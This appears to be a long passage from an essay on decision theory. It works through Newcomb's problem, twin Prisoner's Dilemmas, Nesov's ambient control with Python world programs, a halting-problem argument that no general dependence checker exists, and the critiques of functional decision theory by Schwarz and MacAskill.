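Soares and Fallenstein think cooperation is still sensible against an imperfect twin, one that takes the same action as the agent 90% of the time and the opposite action otherwise. With Yudkowsky and Soares's payoffs, cooperating is then worth $900,000 on average and defecting $101,000. Cooperating has the higher average payoff as long as the chance of a match exceeds 0.5005, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem. The definition by proof doesn't cover such cases, because the agent has no implication to prove when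 a match is only 90% likely. She has to reason with probabilities instead, and it is far from clear how to do that for an action she may be logically certain not to take.

### Two ways of returning "cooperate"

If the agent cooperates with her twin, the twin returns "cooperate", as the table does. The two opponents then look the same from the outside, because each takes no input and gives the same output. Someone who accepts the argument for cooperating with a twin should still defect against the table and cooperate with the twin. To choose well, an agent therefore needs to know more than what her opponent will return. Nesov makes the general point in *notion of preference in ambient control*: "Details of the definitions matter, not only what they define."

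The example is clearest if the word in the table came from a coin toss, so that it agrees with the twin by accident. Yudkowsky and Soares compare two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo. If both work, both must give 7,336 for the sum of 6,288 and 1,048. If both are also pink, that is a coincidence, and the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the one in Paris were green. In this comparison, the sum corresponds to the twin's "cooperate" and the colour to the table's.

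Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems which compute the same function "subjunctively depend" on it. In their functional decision theory, an agent imagines that the function gives a different output and that whatever subjunctively depends on it changes too. Schwarz points out that she is then supposing more than a different present choice. If the theory recommended two-boxing, every agent who had ever followed it would two-box. The twin's move therefore changes along with the agent's in this imagined case, but the result of the coin toss does not.

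But the imagined case is logically impossible, since a function can't have any output other than the one it has. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason about such cases, and Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, lists this among the challenges for their theory. The definition by proof avoids the problem as long as the agent doesn't know which action is the impossible one. She only uses ordinary logic to derive what would follow from each action, and she has to stop once she can refute one.

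An agent might try to tell a table from a twin by testing how its opponent treats other players. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes PrudentBot, a program that does something similar. PrudentBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. It cooperates with its own copy, which meets both conditions. It defects against CooperateBot, which fails the second because it cooperates even with DefectBot.

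But a table can also pass this test. Suppose it has two rows, with "cooperate" beside PrudentBot's code and "defect" beside DefectBot's, and both words were chosen by coin flip. By reading the rows, PrudentBot can prove that the table cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot, so it cooperates and forgoes the extra $1,000 it could have had by defecting. Adding more test opponents would not help, because a larger table could have the right word for each of them too. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* mentions that researchers use lookup tables as a standard example of something that could behave like an agent without having the structure of one. To find out whether its opponent's reply depends on its own choice, PrudentBot would have to examine how the opponent's code produces that reply.

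## How a program can depend on the agent without mentioning it

A program's dependence on an agent's choice is easy to see when the code calls the agent by name. Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* contains three programs for Newcomb's problem that pay the same amounts, but only one shows every place where the program depends on the agent's decision.

### Three programs for one problem

Nesov takes world() from Slepnev. In Python notation it reads:

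```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

This is a slightly different version of the earlier program for Newcomb's problem, and 2 still means taking both boxes. The box2 line runs agent() to get the prediction, and the last line runs it again to get the choice.

Replacing each of the two calls to agent() with the full text of agent() gives one long program with no input and a fixed output. So, as Nesov points out, the calls are not a parameter that the agent fills in. No single element of the program is a control that the agent could set.

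In world2(), a different program makes the prediction:

```
def world2():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

Nesov stipulates that agent2() returns the same value as agent(), but the two need not resemble each other in any other way. For example, one program might sum the whole numbers from 1 to 100 by adding them in turn, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both return 5,050, though their code would have almost nothing in common.

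In world2(), an agent that returns 1 gets $1,000,000 and an agent that returns 2 gets only $1,000, because agent2() returns the same output as agent() and the closed box is empty when that output is 2. A reader who assumes that the decision matters only where the name agent() appears will miss this. They will treat the output of agent2() as fixed, conclude that the closed box contains a fixed amount, and expect taking both boxes to add $1,000. An agent that reasons this way returns 2. Replacing the call to agent() with the agent's code would not help, because the reader would find that code only once in the long program.

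Nesov's last version takes the agent's action as an argument:

```
def world3(action):
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if action == 2 else 0)
```

The agent now runs outside the function, and its output is passed in as "action". Nesov considers this the same problem as world2(). But the code has a parameter for the agent's action, which makes it look as if someone has already worked out how the payoff depends on the agent.

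As a mathematical function, world3 gives $1,000 more for 2 than for 1, whatever agent2() returns. Evaluating it for both arguments gives one of the two-row tables that a causal decision theorist would write. But world3(2) is the actual payoff only if the agent returns 2, in which case the closed box is empty, and world3(1) is the actual payoff only if the agent returns 1, in which case the box contains a million dollars.

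A world program doesn't have to call agent() to depend on the agent's decision. Nesov explained this to a reader of the post who had assumed the call was necessary. He could use another equivalent program, agent3(), for the agent's own choice as well, which would leave no call to agent() in the world program, and the payoff would depend on the agent's decision just as before. He calls this influence *ambient control*, because the agent may exert it from anywhere in the world program where some result follows from its decision.

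### Explicit dependence bias

The payoff in world3(action) depends on the agent through the argument and also through the prediction, which matters just as much. Nesov calls the tendency to count only the argument *explicit dependence bias*.

His remedy is to fill in every argument and then ignore where the pieces came from:

```
def world3'():
    return world3(agent())
```

Replacing the call to world3 with its code turns this program into world2(). The agent then has to work out every dependence from its own definition and the world's alone. For world2(), that takes two short derivations.

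1. Suppose agent() returns 1. Then agent2() also returns 1, so the closed box contains $1,000,000. The agent leaves the open box, and world2() returns 1,000,000.
2. Suppose agent() returns 2. Then agent2() also returns 2, so the closed box is empty. The agent takes the open box too, and world2() returns 1,000.

Both derivations use the fact that agent2() and agent() return the same value. Nesov supplies this fact, which does not appear in the code of world2(). He acknowledges in the comments that an agent may know things about its world program that it could not infer from the code, or could not infer before running out of time. Filling in every argument, as Nesov recommends, removes a misleading hint but does not reveal the hidden dependence. An agent that didn't know the two programs return the same value could still conclude that two-boxing pays $1,000 more.

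Another reader suggested a simpler procedure. For each possible action, the agent could replace every call to agent() in the world's code with that action and run the result, then choose the action with the highest payoff. This works for world(), where putting 1 in both places gives $1,000,000 and putting 2 in both gives $1,000, so the agent takes only the closed box. Nesov replied by pointing to world2(). There the procedure replaces only one call and leaves agent2() running, so 2 always pays $1,000 more than 1.

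In this procedure, the name of a function determines the choice. *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* (2012), a LessWrong post on causal, ambient and updateless decision theory, describes a causal decision theorist who reasons in much the same way. The agent tries to evaluate every function in the world program within a limited number of steps, and treats the result of any function that takes too long as an unknown. This gives it a formula for the payoff in terms of several unknowns, one of which is its own action. It then assumes probabilities for the others and picks the action with the highest average payoff.

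Given world2(), this agent treats agent2() as one of the unknowns and takes both boxes. In a discussion under the post, its author agreed that the result changes if the world calls the agent's own function twice, as world() does. The same unknown then appears in both places, so the agent can see that it influences both and takes one box. The author compares this to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can't tell whether it is facing the boxes or running inside the prediction. The agent two-boxes, or defects against a twin, only if the second function has the same code under a different name.

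That comparison gives a causal decision theorist some reason to treat world() differently from a world whose predictor works in some other way, but no reason to treat it differently from a version of world2() in which agent2() is just agent() renamed. Both programs run the same computations, so an agent that one-boxes in world() and two-boxes in that version of world2() is responding only to the name.

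A causal decision theorist might not accept the word "bias". She may think world3(action) divides the problem in the right place, because the argument is what the agent does now and agent2() finished running before the agent chose. She can know that the two programs agree and still hold the prediction fixed, as she does with her twin's move. When Nesov says this reading makes it harder to solve the problem correctly, he assumes that one-boxing is correct. But even a two-boxer needs to find the hidden link between the two programs to know how much money to expect.

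### Looking for a hidden copy

In the 2011 exchange, the commenter who called the puzzle badly posed thought a simple rule would prevent the confusion. He considered agent() and agent2() hidden parameters, because the world programs used these names without defining them. Programmers call such names *unbound references*. When Nesov asked how anyone could tell whether code contained any, the commenter suggested giving it to a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, and seeing whether it reports an error. A person could also check by looking for a definition of every symbol in the code.

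This check would catch all three programs as printed above, since none of them defines agent() or agent2(), and it would also catch accidental references to the agent. But Nesov pointed out that it is easy to get around. A programmer can paste the agent's source code into the world program as agent2() and rename every symbol. Every symbol is then defined, so the compiler reports no error, and the prediction still matches the choice.

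A reader might spot a pasted copy by comparing the two texts, so Nesov imagined one that is harder to find. The builder first obfuscates the renamed copy, rewriting its code so that it does the same thing but is very hard to follow. The builder then runs the copy inside an interpreter, on an emulated computer (one imitated by a program on another computer), inside a web browser, on another simulated machine. Finally, the builder obfuscates the whole stack again and puts it in a world program that also contains a planet and several billion people. Nesov asked how anyone could make sure that such a world did not depend on the agent.

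Emulation is especially hard for a symbol check to detect because it turns code into data. An emulator stores the copied agent as a long list of numbers, each a written constant like the entries in a lookup table. The program can still depend on the agent because it executes those numbers as instructions instead of returning one of them. To tell an emulator from a lookup table, a checker has to examine what the program does with its list.

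As part of his proposal to give worlds access only to policies, the commenter replied that Nesov could not hide a copy this way, because the agent's policy does not yet exist when someone writes the world. Nesov answered that copying an agent requires only its code, which can be available long before anyone has worked out what policy it will produce.

Comparing what programs do is more promising than checking their symbols. The 2012 post adds a second component to its agent, a "Correlator", which searches for proofs that two functions return the same value because their code has a similar structure. If the agent can prove that agent2() and agent() return the same value despite their different names, it can replace two unknowns with one and work out that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. The post defines causal decision theory as an agent without a Correlator, and describes updateless and ambient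 decision theory as having one.

The agent needs such proofs because it cannot check the agreement by running both programs. To simulate itself completely, it would have to simulate its own simulation of itself, and so on forever. So according to the post, simulation alone cannot show the agent even that its own output equals its own output, however many steps it has.

The author also wondered whether running code and comparing code might together be enough to recognise every such agreement. A commenter doubted it, giving the example of two programs, f() and g(), that both take too long to run and may have quite different code. The sums f() + g() and g() + f() must be equal, and the commenter said a general theorem prover would handle this with the rule that the order of addition doesn't matter. The author derived that rule by comparing definitions of addition, but conceded that to use it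 the agent would have to work on any piece of code, including code that appears nowhere in the world program.

The same gap could hide a predictor's dependence on the agent even if nobody designed it to. If the predictor adds up the agent's reasons in a different order, or replaces a long calculation with a formula, it may always agree with the agent even though comparing their structures reveals no match. A better theorem prover will detect more of these cases, but that leaves open whether any prover could detect them all.

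### Why no general test exists

Nesov said only that detecting logical dependence looked algorithmically impossible. The argument below, which is not his, addresses his problem with the standard method for proving that a test cannot exist.

It relies on the *halting problem*, the task of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. The answer is easy to see for some programs, but finding it for others would mean solving a famous problem in mathematics. For example, a program could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture says there is no such number, but nobody has proved or disproved it, so nobody knows whether the program stops.

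Take any such program and call it M. Now build a world around it:

```
def W_M(action, n):
    if M halts within n steps:
        return 1000000 if copy() == 1 else 0
    return 1000
```

Here copy() is a copy of the agent, and n is a whole number. The world runs M for at most n steps. If M has stopped by then, the world runs the copy and pays $1,000,000 if the copy returns 1 and nothing if it returns 2. If M is still running, the world pays $1,000. The code never uses the argument "action", so the payoff can depend on the agent only through the copy.

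W_M always returns a payoff because it runs M for a limited number of steps and the agent is a program that finishes. W_M has a *live link* to the agent if, for at least one n, having the copy return the other action would change the payoff.

1. If M never halts, W_M pays $1,000 for every n. The copy never runs, and there is no live link.
2. If M halts after 5,000 steps, say, then W_M runs the copy whenever n is at least 5,000 and pays according to its answer. There is a live link.
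3. Suppose somebody had a test that could take any world program and always say correctly whether it has a live link. To find out whether M halts, they could write out W_M, which is a purely mechanical job, and apply the test. A "yes" would mean that M halts and a "no" that it never does.
4. That would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. So there is no such test.

If M is the program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, then whether W_M can ever respond to the agent is an open question in number theory, because nobody knows whether the copy of the agent in W_M's code ever runs.

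It is easier to establish that W_M has a live link than that it doesn't. If the link is live, M eventually stops, so running M for long enough will reveal it. But if M has not stopped after a trillion steps, it might still stop on the next one. We can sometimes prove that M runs forever, but no method finds a proof for every M that does. Including W_M in a class of worlds *known not to depend* on the agent requires such a proof.

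The argument rules out a test that works for every program and every n, but it does not show that a typical world is hard to check. For a single n, anyone can run M for n steps to find out whether the copy runs, though for a large n this might take longer than the age of the universe.

The definition of dependence by proof also avoids the halting problem, because it applies to a reasoner who stops at some limit. There are finitely many proofs up to a given length, so one could list them all and check whether the two implications are among them. Slepnev's agent does more or less this when it searches for proofs. But the list is very long, since a 20-symbol alphabet allows about 10^260 strings of 200 symbols, and proofs about real programs would be much longer than 200 symbols. If a search finds no dependence, a longer proof might still reveal one.

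### What a cautious checker can certify

A checker can be useful without classifying every program correctly. It can certify only the programs it can prove have no live link and refuse the rest. It will refuse some harmless programs, but it will never certify a dangerous one. Compilers take the same approach when they speed up code, deleting a calculation only if they can show that nothing uses the result.

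Wei Dai's updateless agent could use such a checker. According to *Towards a New Decision Theory*, when the agent receives an input, it may find that some of the programs it cares about never call it with that input and are logically independent of its output. It can safely ignore those programs when it works out the consequences of a choice. A symbol check might help with the condition about calls, but programs like agent2() require the condition about logical independence. If the agent fails to recognise a program it could ignore, it only wastes time on extra calculation, but if it wrongly ignores the predictor in world2(), it takes both boxes and ends up $999,000 poorer.

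Literal tables are the simplest class that a checker can certify. The checker must confirm that the list is finite, that every entry is a written number, and that the rest of the code only picks an entry and returns it. The proof about the commuter's January bonus then applies to each entry.

*GAZP vs. GLUT*, a LessWrong post on philosophical zombies, illustrates a lookup table with the products of numbers between 1 and 100. A programmer can write an algorithm that multiplies the two numbers, or compute all 10,000 products in advance and store them. A checker that recognizes only tables will certify the stored version and reject the algorithm, although both give the same answers. The certificate therefore applies to the code, not to the mathematical function it computes.

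Adding rules to accept multiplication or any fixed sum of written numbers would let the checker certify more programs. But no set of rules that a computer can apply will accept every harmless program without also accepting a dangerous one. If one did, running the checker on W_M alongside M itself would again solve the halting problem, because eventually either the checker would certify W_M or M would halt.

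Someone might hope to avoid all this by banning loops, the instructions that make a program repeat itself. If functions also cannot call themselves, every program must finish after a limited number of steps, so the halting problem disappears. But this restriction doesn't keep the agent out. Here is a loop that adds three numbers:

```
total = 0
for i in [1, 2, 3]:
    total = total + i
```

A programmer can "unroll" it by writing out each repetition:

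```
total = 0
total = total + 1
total = total + 2
total = total + 3
```

The same trick works for any agent with a fixed limit on its running time. Suppose the agent always finishes within a million steps. A programmer can write out the instructions for one step of the computer that runs it and paste them a million times in a row. The resulting program has no loops and returns whatever the agent returns, so a world without loops can still contain a complete predictor. The program would be long, but far shorter than the commuter's world table for ten mornings, which has 10^616 rows.

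Banning loops doesn't make the remaining programs easy to check either. Suppose a world reads 100 switches, each on or off, and runs the copied agent only if the switches meet some complicated condition. To determine whether the copy ever runs, a checker has to determine whether any setting of the switches meets the condition. This is the *satisfiability problem*. A checker could try every setting, but there are about 1.3 × 10^30 of them. Many practical cases have shortcuts, but for every known method, the work grows exponentially with the number of switches in the worst case.

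A lookup table avoids these difficulties because it never uses one result to compute another. The unrolled agent does this in almost every line, which is enough to reproduce the agent's reasoning. A restriction that excludes every possible copy of the agent must limit how much a world can compute, and a world that computes very little cannot contain much of what agents usually deal with.

Someone designing a thought experiment can accept that limitation and describe only worlds that a checker would certify. The commuter cannot, because she has to decide how to get to work in the world she lives in, which includes a neighbour who copied her policy and an employer who has watched her come to work for years. A cautious checker would reject any program that described these people in full, since it could not rule out that one of them was working out what she would do.

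Nesov ended this part of the exchange by saying that the details of copying didn't matter. His point was that very convoluted worlds can depend on an agent's action even though it isn't feasible to discover that they do, or how, and that "we don't get to choose the real world."

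## When whatever wrote the table depends on the agent

Even if a designer allows only literal tables, something has to write each one. The commuter's employer could work out how she was going to travel and then print a list of bonuses. Any checker would certify the list, because every entry is a constant, but if the commuter were going to decide differently, the employer would have printed a different list. Nesov's other objection to GLUTs concerns tables written this way.

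### One writer and two tables

In Nesov's world3(), the writer is agent2(), the predictor that always returns the same value as agent(). Once agent2() has finished, the rest of the program amounts to one of two tables:

| Action | Payoffs if agent2() returned 1 | Payoffs if agent2() returned 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (closed box only) | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| 2 (both boxes) | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in either table. But an agent that one-boxes always faces the table on the left, and an agent that two-boxes always faces the one on the right, so no agent receives $1,001,000 or $0. The agent's decision selects a row, which changes the payoff by $1,000, and also determines which table the agent faces, which changes the payoff by $1,000,000.

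The agent still has something to decide, as Nesov explains in *Controlling Constant Programs*, because it doesn't yet know what it will return. But it can't change one table into the other. If it returns 1, then agent2() returned 1 all along, and the closed box has held the million since before the agent started thinking.

This is consistent with the proof about the January bonus, which showed that a printed entry cannot depend on the agent, whoever printed it, because that proof begins with the reasoner reading the entry. An agent in front of a closed box can't read the contents and knows only how the writer works. From that it can prove that one-boxing implies a full box and two-boxing an empty one, so the contents depend on its action under the definition by proof. If somebody opens the lid, the agent can prove what is inside and the dependence disappears. So Nesov can call a table independent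 of the agent and still worry about who wrote it, because an agent may know how the writer works without having read the table.

### A writer who makes mistakes

No real employer predicts perfectly. Let *a* be the probability that the closed box is full if the agent one-boxes, and *b* the probability that it is full if the agent two-boxes. On average, one-boxing yields $1,000,000 × *a* and two-boxing yields $1,000,000 × *b* + $1,000, so one-boxing yields more whenever *a* − *b* is greater than 0.001.

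If the writer is right with the same probability *p* whatever the agent does, then *a* − *b* = 2*p* − 1, which gives the familiar threshold of *p* = 0.5005.

| Chance the writer is right | Average for one-boxing | Average for two-boxing | Advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | −$1,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 | $0 |
| 0.51 | $510,000 | $491,000 | $19,000 |
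| 0.75 | $750,000 | $251,000 | $499,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 | $979,000 |

The top row shows what happens if the writer tosses a fair coin. A biased coin changes the averages but not the $1,000 difference between them. If the coin makes the writer put the million in the box nine times out of ten, *a* and *b* are both 0.9, and the averages are $900,000 and $901,000.

A causal decision theorist can accept every figure in the table and still take both boxes. She treats the contents of the box as fixed, just as she treats her twin's move as fixed, so she calculates that taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more than taking one, however accurately the writer predicts her choice.

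### The case for ignoring a table's history

The causal view is most persuasive when the agent can see into the boxes. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines looking at an empty box and asking what would happen if you took only that one. He says the natural answer in English is that you would get an empty box. He allows that if the predictor is very reliable, the question can also be read as asking what the predictor would have foreseen, but he says the ordinary reading is still available and stands out much more when the predictor is less reliable.

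Schwarz's main example is blackmail. Someone has done something that would ruin him if it came out, and he can keep it quiet by paying $1, once. Under functional decision theory, he should refuse, because people who would refuse are unlikely to be blackmailed. "How is that even relevant?" asks Schwarz. The man is already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is not one of his options. Schwarz adds that the blackmailer is very reliable but not infallible, so even a man who refuses may be blackmailed. He also stipulates that nothing similar will ever happen to the man again, so refusing cannot earn him a useful reputation.

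Schwarz calls the advice to refuse "insane", but he admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. Comparing results is not a neutral test either. Among people who are being blackmailed, those who pay do better. Across a whole population, those who would refuse may do better because they receive fewer threats. In the comments, Schwarz says he would rather see which theory gives better results over a wide range of problems, "no matter how these problems came about". That amounts to giving everyone the same tables and seeing who collects the most, and a two-boxer collects $1,000 more from each table in world3(). But this test assumes that a table's origin is irrelevant, which the one-boxer disputes, while averaging over the whole population assumes that the origin matters.

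Schwarz also points out that one can build an agent that resists blackmail without giving up causal decision theory. For example, the man could be so proud that he would rather be ruined than pay. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build a causal agent that cares what happens to others. It would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), by the philosopher William MacAskill, gives a more extreme example. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if they take that box. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she expected the agent to take the right box, and she left a note saying so. Her predictions were wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person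 in the universe and will never face a predictor again.

According to MacAskill, functional decision theory recommends the left box. If the agent's algorithm returned "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen this and put no bomb in the box, and the agent would have saved $100. He thinks this recommendation violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a basic constraint on any plausible theory, which says that an agent who knows for certain what each option will bring should take the one that brings the most.

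Abram Demski, who researches theories of this kind, replied under the post. He thinks every decision problem should come with a procedure for putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's "construction", and that we should judge an agent by its average result over everything the construction might produce. Agents that would take the left box save $100 in nearly every run and burn in one run out of a trillion trillion. By that measure, taking the left box is better unless the agent would pay more than $10^26 to avoid burning.

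MacAskill rejects this standard. Suppose someone used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. By her earlier beliefs avocado was the better choice, yet she should obviously order hummus. Demski replies that the earlier beliefs should be used to compare policies. "Order whichever I turn out to like" beats "always order avocado" even by the beliefs she held before tasting anything. His standard therefore gives the usual advice about sandwiches. It gives unusual advice in the bomb case because what the agent would do on seeing the bomb affects whether it sees one.

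What the predictor examined also matters. Another commenter asked what the predictor's simulation of the agent saw. If it saw a left box with no bomb, the predictor learned nothing about how the agent responds to bombs, and even an updateless agent takes the right box. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) avoids this problem by stipulating that the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing the bomb.

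That post says the debate is at an impasse and suggests that theories like functional decision theory are really about commitment. They describe what it would have been good to bind oneself to beforehand, and the question of which choice is rational can be left to decision theory proper. MacAskill similarly proposes using causal decision theory to assess characters and rules as well as acts. Defecting may then be the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma even though it is better to be the sort of person who cooperates. A two-boxer can accept either proposal, agreeing that a table's history matters a great deal to someone designing an agent but denying that it matters to the agent once the table is in front of it.

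### What the writer looked at

MacAskill's other objections apply even if some histories do matter. A predictor doesn't need to run anything like the agent's algorithm. She might know only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. She might have records of the agent's earlier choices, or have painted a box in the agent's favourite colour. On the most natural reading, functional decision theory treats these links as mere statistical correlation and recommends two-boxing. MacAskill thinks this defeats the purpose of the theory, because the appeal of one-boxing doesn't seem to depend on how the predictor made her forecast.

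Suppose that in his example of the Scots, half the players are Scottish and half English, 60% of the Scots and 40% of the English one-box, and the predictor gives every Scot a full box and every English player an empty one. Then 60% of one-boxers find the million, but only 40% of two-boxers do, so one-boxers average $600,000 and two-boxers $401,000. But a Scottish player who knows the rule will find a full box whatever she does. Among Scots, two-boxers get $1,001,000 and one-boxers get $1,000,000. Two-boxing makes her richer, which is the test one-boxers favour, so functional decision theory seems right to recommend it here.

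Records of earlier choices are a harder case. The agent's own algorithm may have produced those choices, so a defender could argue that the predictor has consulted the algorithm's output without running it again. It is unclear whether this counts as the right kind of dependence, and MacAskill complains that the theory gives no way to decide.

MacAskill also argues that a tiny difference in how a predictor works should not reverse a decision theory's advice. His example is a physical process, S, that makes some people inclined to one-box and also causes their closed box to contain the million. Functional decision theory recommends two-boxing, since nobody is predicting anything. If a person instead sees from S what the player will do and puts the money in by hand, the theory presumably recommends one-boxing, although the only change is that the influence of S passes through a person. He asks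 what the theory would recommend if this person only partly understood what they were doing. He also imagines making S more complicated in small steps until it is a full predictor, and the advice would have to switch at some step.

One reader replied that sudden switches are normal in any theory that compares expected values, since an option worth 0.999 loses to one worth 1 and a small change can reverse the order. That is true, but the options are usually nearly equal in value when such switches happen. If the writer is right with probability 0.5004, two-boxing averages $200 more than one-boxing, and at 0.5006 one-boxing averages $200 more. MacAskill can keep the process 99% reliable at every step. A tiny physical change would then take two-boxing from $1,000 better than one-boxing to $979,000 worse under functional decision theory.

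A defender might smooth out the jump by adding uncertainty. Suppose the agent assigns probability *r* to the two computations being tied together, so that the prediction always matches its choice, and otherwise regards the contents as fixed. One-boxing gains $999,000 if there is a tie and loses $1,000 if there isn't, so it is the better choice when *r* is above 0.001. As S becomes more like a predictor, *r* can rise gradually, and the advice switches where the two options have equal expected value.

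This only works if there is a fact for the agent to be uncertain about, and MacAskill doubts that there is. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators run the same algorithm if people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, but the foreign one computes something different if the sign means what it means to us. MacAskill thinks only our choice of interpretation settles which is the case, and that the same goes for whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm. The reader who defended sudden switches thought we need facts about which computations a physical system performs for other purposes too, such as saying whether an organism is suffering, but he agreed that nobody has a satisfactory account of them.

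### Whether an agent can control its own thought experiment

Nesov suggested that an agent might control the setup of its own thought experiment, which is a stronger claim than saying that a table's writer may study the agent.

In the blackmail example, the blackmailer makes a threat only if he expects the victim to pay, so the victim's policy helps to determine whether there is a threat to respond to. Schwarz gives a stranger example as an objection to functional decision theory. A man is deciding whether to have children, and knows they would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist and be miserable. So the theory tells him to have children. In this example the father writes the table, and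 his decision determines whether his son exists to face it.

One reader thought the story was inconsistent, because each father must have had a father who reasoned the same way, and so on without end. Schwarz replied that he never meant the link between generations to be certain. He still saw no sense in which followers of the theory do better in this case.

In *Notes on "Can you control the past"* (2022), Nate Soares, who helped develop functional decision theory, suggests a limit to this sort of control. An agent can control only what comes after the earliest point where something runs that agent, or at least its decision algorithm. The algorithm is much smaller than the whole agent with its memories, so it may run in many more places, including inside a predictor that knows nothing about the agent's childhood. By this standard, an agent may control payoffs that a predictor wrote after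 running the agent's algorithm, but it can't control how a coin landed before anything like the agent existed.

The person who invents a thought experiment also writes a table. MacAskill puts a bomb in the left box without first finding out what his reader would do, so the reader has no control over it. But an author cannot put every agent into every story. Suppose the predictor never made mistakes and had forecast how the agent would respond to seeing the bomb. If the agent would take the left box even then, the predictor would have left out the bomb, so no consistent version of the story has this agent seeing a bomb. Demski says the construction "breaks" in such cases, and he thinks this can count in favour of a decision theory, since its followers never end up in the bad situation.

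Nesov's remark is defensible in the sense that an agent's policy can rule out some setups and can influence others through a process that uses the agent's algorithm. It does not follow that the agent can make an author write a different story.

### Taking part in the writing

A causal decision theorist who doesn't care about a table's history might still one-box if she isn't sure the table is finished. The predictor may make its forecast by simulating her in such detail that the simulation has the same experiences she does. In that case, she cannot tell whether she is the real player or the simulation.

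Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study how widely this argument applies. If the agent is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 more. If it is the real player, one-boxing costs it $1,000. If the agent thinks the two are equally likely, its expected gain from one-boxing is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500. One-boxing is better whenever the agent's probability of being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001.

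This influence differs in kind from Nesov's. Cooper and colleagues point out that the agent affects either the prediction or the real choice, but never both, whereas a logical tie would let it settle both at once. The causal decision theorist still holds that an act matters only through what it causes, but she is unsure where she is, and so which of the two her act affects.

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a LessWrong post by a mathematics student, says the argument has to assume that a reliable predictor must be a simulator. The post defends this assumption on the grounds that if the predictor could not reproduce some process in the agent's head, the agent could use that process to choose unpredictably. The argument also assumes that a simulated agent wants the real one to get rich. The author admits that the argument may fail here, since a selfish simulation that is about to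 be switched off has no reason to care whether the real agent gets a million. A commenter defends the general idea by comparing it to knowing that you are descended from a famous person without knowing whether you are a grandchild or a great-grandchild. That kind of uncertainty poses no problem for causal decision theory.

A similar reply to Schwarz was that a blackmail victim who refuses to pay is probably just a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's calculations. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. A simulation is harder to dismiss this way, because it exists and has the same evidence as the real player. But Schwarz could still ask why anyone should believe the blackmailer runs simulations.

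An imperfect predictor can fit the same pattern. Suppose it tosses a coin. On heads it fills the box at random, and on tails it simulates the agent and copies the result, which makes it right 75% of the time. Philosophers disagree about how to count copies of oneself, so the agent's probability of being the simulation is a quarter on one view and a third on another. Either is far more than the agent needs to prefer one-boxing.

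Cooper and colleagues also consider writers that respond to the agent in more complicated ways. In one example, an agent called Dorothea has a twin whose chance of cooperating is a nonlinear function of her own. Dorothea can treat the twin as running three simulations of her and, five times out of six, doing what most of them do. The twin makes the choice twice, so there are six simulations and one original, and Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being a simulation. Cooper and colleagues prove that whenever the writer's response changes smoothly with the agent's probability of each action, a causal agent with suitable beliefs about where it is can settle on the policy that looked best beforehand.

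A predictor might respond abruptly to small changes in an agent's probabilities, for example by filling the box only if the agent is certain to one-box and leaving it empty if the chance is 99.9%. If predictors can respond this way, no theory about which copy one might be will always lead a causal agent to the best policy, if the theory meets two modest conditions. The agent must give some probability to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that cannot arise.

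The argument is also less natural when the writer doesn't simulate anybody. Cooper and colleagues mention a predictor that reads the agent's genes. Unless a causal agent is uncertain about who it is, it has no reason to one-box there, or even to commit to one-boxing at any time after its birth. They suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with a prediction that is bound to match its action, even if the prediction is only a thought in the predictor's mind. A causal decision theorist who cannot believe that she might be such a prediction will conclude that the table is already written and take both boxes.

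## Requiring that the world see only the agent's policy

The commenter who called the 2011 puzzle badly posed suggested a remedy for hidden dependence. If a predictor responds to what the agent would do, a properly written world should take what the agent would do as an input.

In his scheme, which he gave for deterministic problems, the policy is the world's only argument. The world may run the policy any number of times, including zero. Each time, it passes in what the agent would know at that point and gets back a decision, either real or predicted. The world may not refer to the agent's choices in any other way, and the policy gets no information about the world except what the world passes to it.

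### Newcomb's problem as a function of the policy

With 1 for the closed box alone and 2 for both, Newcomb's problem in this format is:

```
def world(policy):
    closed = 1000000 if policy() == 1 else 0
    opened = 1000 if policy() == 2 else 0
    return closed + opened
```

The first line inside the function is the predictor and the second is the player. Both run the policy that came in as the argument, so the whole function fits in two rows:

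| Policy | Closed box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | full | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | empty | $1,000 |

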